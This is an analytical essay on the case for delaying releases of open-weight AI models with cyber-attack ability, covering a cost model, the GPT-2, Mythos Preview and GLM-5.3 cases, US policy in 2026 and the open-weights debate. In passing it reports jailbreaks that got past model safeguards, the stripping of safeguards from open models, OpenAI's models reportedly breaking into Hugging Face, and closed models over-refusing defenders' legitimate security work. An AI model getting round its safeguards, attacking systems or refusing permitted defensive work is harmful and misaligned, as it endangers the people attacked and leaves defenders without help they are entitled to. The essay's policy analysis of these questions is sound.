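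Once a model's weights are open, the main obstacle to running it is hardware, and volunteers soon lower the hardware requirements. By 2 September, about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, several groups had released compressed versions that need less memory, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis on the Italian site noze.

### "Others will release this soon anyway"

Holding back a model can protect people only until someone else releases an equivalent. Developers often defend an open release on these grounds, arguing that an equivalent will soon be published anyway, so holding back would deprive users of the model's benefits and protect nobody. But how useful the delay is depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in that time.

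Let L be the expected number of months until another developer publishes a model with the same dangerous capability. A release counts only if it gives attackers what publishing the first model would give them. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview but kept GPT-5.5's parameters private, so that release would not have made it harmless to publish Mythos Preview's parameters.

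Suppose defenders need d months to organise before they can do useful work, each month of work then prevents damage worth g, and each month of delay costs legitimate users c. The net gain from holding is

g(L − d) − cL

when L is longer than d. If L is shorter, defenders achieve nothing in time and the hold simply costs cL. The next table uses invented values: d is one month, g is $12 million and c is $5 million.

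| Expected lag | Damage prevented | Benefits lost | Net gain from holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0 | $5 million | −$5 million |
| 6 months | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million |

With these values the hold breaks even at a lag of 1.7 months. If the developer thinks lags of one month and six months are equally likely, holding still gains $12.5 million on average. The developer can also end the hold as soon as a rival publishes, but can't undo a publication that turns out to be a mistake. So uncertainty about the lag is usually a reason to hold for a short time and then review the decision.

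The result depends just as much on the defenders. If they organised before the announcement, d is zero and even a one-month hold gains $7 million. If too few people can write and install fixes, so that a month of work prevents only $4 million of damage, publishing is better under the formula at any lag. But the formula assumes that most of the damage comes from weaknesses still open on release day. Where attackers would cause harm at a steady rate, postponing the release avoids several months of that harm, even if defenders do nothing. For a capability that could kill many people, that alone might justify a hold.

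Measured lags reflect developers' past behavior, which may change once one of them holds back a model. If a hold persuades the next developer to wait an extra three months, a one-month lag becomes four months and the loss of $5 million becomes a gain of $16 million. If it encourages a rival to release sooner to win the waiting customers, a six-month lag might fall to three months, reducing the gain from $30 million to $9 million.

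The argument that others will publish soon can also be true for each developer and still lead the group to the wrong choice. In a group of five developers, each a month apart and with nobody else close behind, the first would see that holding alone would give defenders only one month, which isn't worth the cost, and would publish. If all five held, defenders would have five months and the net gain would be $23 million. An agreement between developers could prevent this, though it would have to include every developer able to publish.

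There is some evidence that restrictions on one model help its competitors. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) found that American limits on access to leading models had increased businesses' interest in open ones. That gives open-model developers more customers, and perhaps more reason to publish. The timing of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 launch is weaker evidence. Z.ai released the model to its subscribers the morning after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it could not have trained a model overnight, and Nolan, in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, concedes that the two events are "not strictly connected".

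### OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters. It worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI wanted time to look for misuse, study how convincing people found the text and improve methods of detecting it. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other checks.

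By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases of their own, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped a plan to publish a copy after talking to OpenAI. But on 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-size replica that had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

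The hold therefore gained about six months, though its last 75 days added little. Six months was enough for the studies OpenAI had planned. It's much harder to judge whether the hold prevented any harm, because such a weak model might have been little use to criminals anyway. The best lesson from the case is that other developers sometimes wait when asked, but a single small team can end the wait for everyone.

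### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations to give defenders a head start. It set no end date and could not have kept to one, because the head start would end whenever someone else published an equivalent model. Z.ai did so less than five months later with GLM-5.3. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched by then, so the delay was too short for getting them fixed.

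The delay did more to improve Anthropic's safeguards. The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. In the month before the release, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) for Fable 5, though it expected people to find narrower ones.

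Of the three cases, this one best supports holding the model back. An open equivalent took a long time to appear, and the first partners could begin work on the day of the announcement. Publishing the parameters in April would have given attackers the same tools before defenders had fixed anything.

### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to publish the parameters about two weeks later, so that it could first finish its safety tests and strengthen the model's protections. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios, Z.ai claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

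Most accounts date the publication to 28 August, but the noze analysis *GLM-5.3* puts it on 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. With the earlier date, the hold would be 11 days and the lag behind Mythos Preview would be 140 days instead of 143.

The two-week hold may have been long enough to run tests, but the *GLM-5.3* model card does not report what the safety review found. The hold was too short for patching, which usually takes about two months in all. It also could not make the protections last. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after publication, and Anthropic's researchers later got past the protections with simple techniques.

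A longer hold might have given defenders more time. The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, 82 days after Z.ai's announcement. If it is as good at cyber attacks as GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have given defenders almost twelve weeks instead of two. But in August, Z.ai could not have known when a rival would publish.

Z.ai also wrote a security review requirement into the licence. A company that sells access to the model must pass Z.ai's review before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into their own products, or only pass requests on to another host, are exempt.

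The condition gives Z.ai some influence over how the largest cloud companies offer the model. It does very little to prevent misuse, because criminals can ignore a licence and smaller hosting companies don't need the review. The largest hosts are also among those best able to watch for suspicious customers, so a slow review could push users towards hosts that watch less carefully. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a standard licence without the condition, and by 2 September people had downloaded it more than four times as often as the full model.

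*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for cyber work. A developer can require registration indefinitely, but withholding parameters protects nobody once they are released. Z.ai's and Anthropic's delays would have been easier to judge if each company had announced a latest release date and a condition for release, such as fixes being installed for a given share of severe flaws.

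### What the US government did in 2026

| Date | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 orders a framework for testing models before release | Participation is voluntary |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June |
| Early August | The White House completes the framework | Still unpublished on 10 September |
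| July to November | Officials debate a ban on Chinese open-weight models, then milder measures | No ban |

The announcement of Mythos Preview prompted the June order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) recounts that President Trump called off a first signing on 21 May and signed a revised version twelve days later. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified test of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

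The 30-day review therefore happens before even selected defenders get access. If open developers take five months to catch up from the day a model is ready, a full 30-day review leaves outside defenders four months. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) shows that the May draft allowed up to 90 days, which would have left two months, while some in the industry wanted only 14 days. A longer review can still be worthwhile if officials use it to find and fix flaws in government systems. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help defenders do more in each month of the lag.

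Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and required a licence for anyone outside the United States, and any foreign national inside it, to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's security systems were better protected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the licence requirement the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

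Anthropic described a narrower problem. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, foreign attackers could already do everything in the Amazon report, and restricting Fable 5 did not increase their lag on those tasks. The government may still have worried that the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities.

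Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also refuses harmless programming requests more often, which CyberScoop expected to make defensive work harder. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Many Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for access to Mythos 5. Christopher Padilla, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, welcomed the reversal but criticised the government's ad hoc policymaking.

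The White House met the order's 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but would not reveal its contents, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, describes a meeting on 4 August at which officials told companies that open-weight models would not be tested for now. The same article quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who doubts that a company could really refuse to take part once the White House considered its model a security risk. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whom officials sometimes approved one by one.

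The framework therefore covers only models that developers can still withdraw, which excludes open models. One reason may be that the most capable open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American process has little influence over their developers. In September six American companies, but no Chinese developers, signed further commitments on audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

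After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the administration revived the idea of banning Chinese open models, though Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, explains that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce on models people can download. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the alternatives under discussion, including limits on government purchases and security warnings. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and declined it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, confirmed in October that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List, which restricts American trade with foreign companies. In November officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms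 to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

A US ban on using open models would not stop criminals abroad, or those at home who already had a copy. It would mainly restrict law-abiding companies, including those that use the models for defence. It would be most likely to lengthen the lag indirectly, by reducing the income that pays for the next open model.

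### The case for open weights

With an open-weight model, a hospital can analyse confidential records without sending them to another company, and a user can keep working if the developer changes its terms or goes out of business. Customers of a closed model risk losing access, as happened during the 19 days when nobody could use Fable 5. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone without a signal.

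Open weights let researchers examine a model's parameters, change them and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Researchers also don't need the developer's permission to look for dangerous abilities. Government institutes and outside companies, for example, could publish unfavourable results about GLM-5.3 and adjust its settings when the first scores looked wrong.

Open models also put pressure on prices and give customers an alternative to closed ones. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from the hosting company Vercel showing that open models' share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions because it sells chips to anyone who runs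 a model, but the concern about concentration is still reasonable.

The argument from defence has a strong recent example. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading American models. The models' safeguards blocked its requests, Axios reports, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating an attack often means analysing malicious code, which an automated filter can easily mistake for preparing an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can help stop millions more.

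Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse its requests, and registered access to a closed model could in principle have provided one. But a company may not have time to apply during a breach, and it may not want to send its logs to an outside developer, especially the one whose models broke in. The example supports making good open models available to defenders. It less strongly supports publishing the most capable ones immediately, because GLM-5.2 was useful despite being several months behind the frontier.

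### The case against

Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so a developer has to be right about the model's dangers on the day it publishes them. If testers find a new way to misuse a closed model a month after release, the developer can block that misuse for every user. With an open model, the people most likely to misuse it can keep the old version.

They can also remove its safeguards, if it has any. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Attackers can therefore benefit from the same lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face's investigators.

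Closed models have serious weaknesses too. According to The Next Web, researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Until the developers block these jailbreaks, a determined attacker may get almost as much from those services as from an open model. The developer of a closed model can repair it, monitor its use and ban accounts, but keeping a model closed is much less useful if the developer neglects these measures.

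SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't replace its systems that quickly. He objects to publishing dangerous capabilities, a much narrower position than opposing open models in general. Private users, researchers and small companies can get most of the benefits of open models without a model that can write exploits.

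A developer could therefore publish a capable general model without the training that makes it good at attacks. Z.ai had that choice to some extent, because it had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. Someone else could add the training later, but they would need expertise and computing power, and defenders would gain the time it took them.
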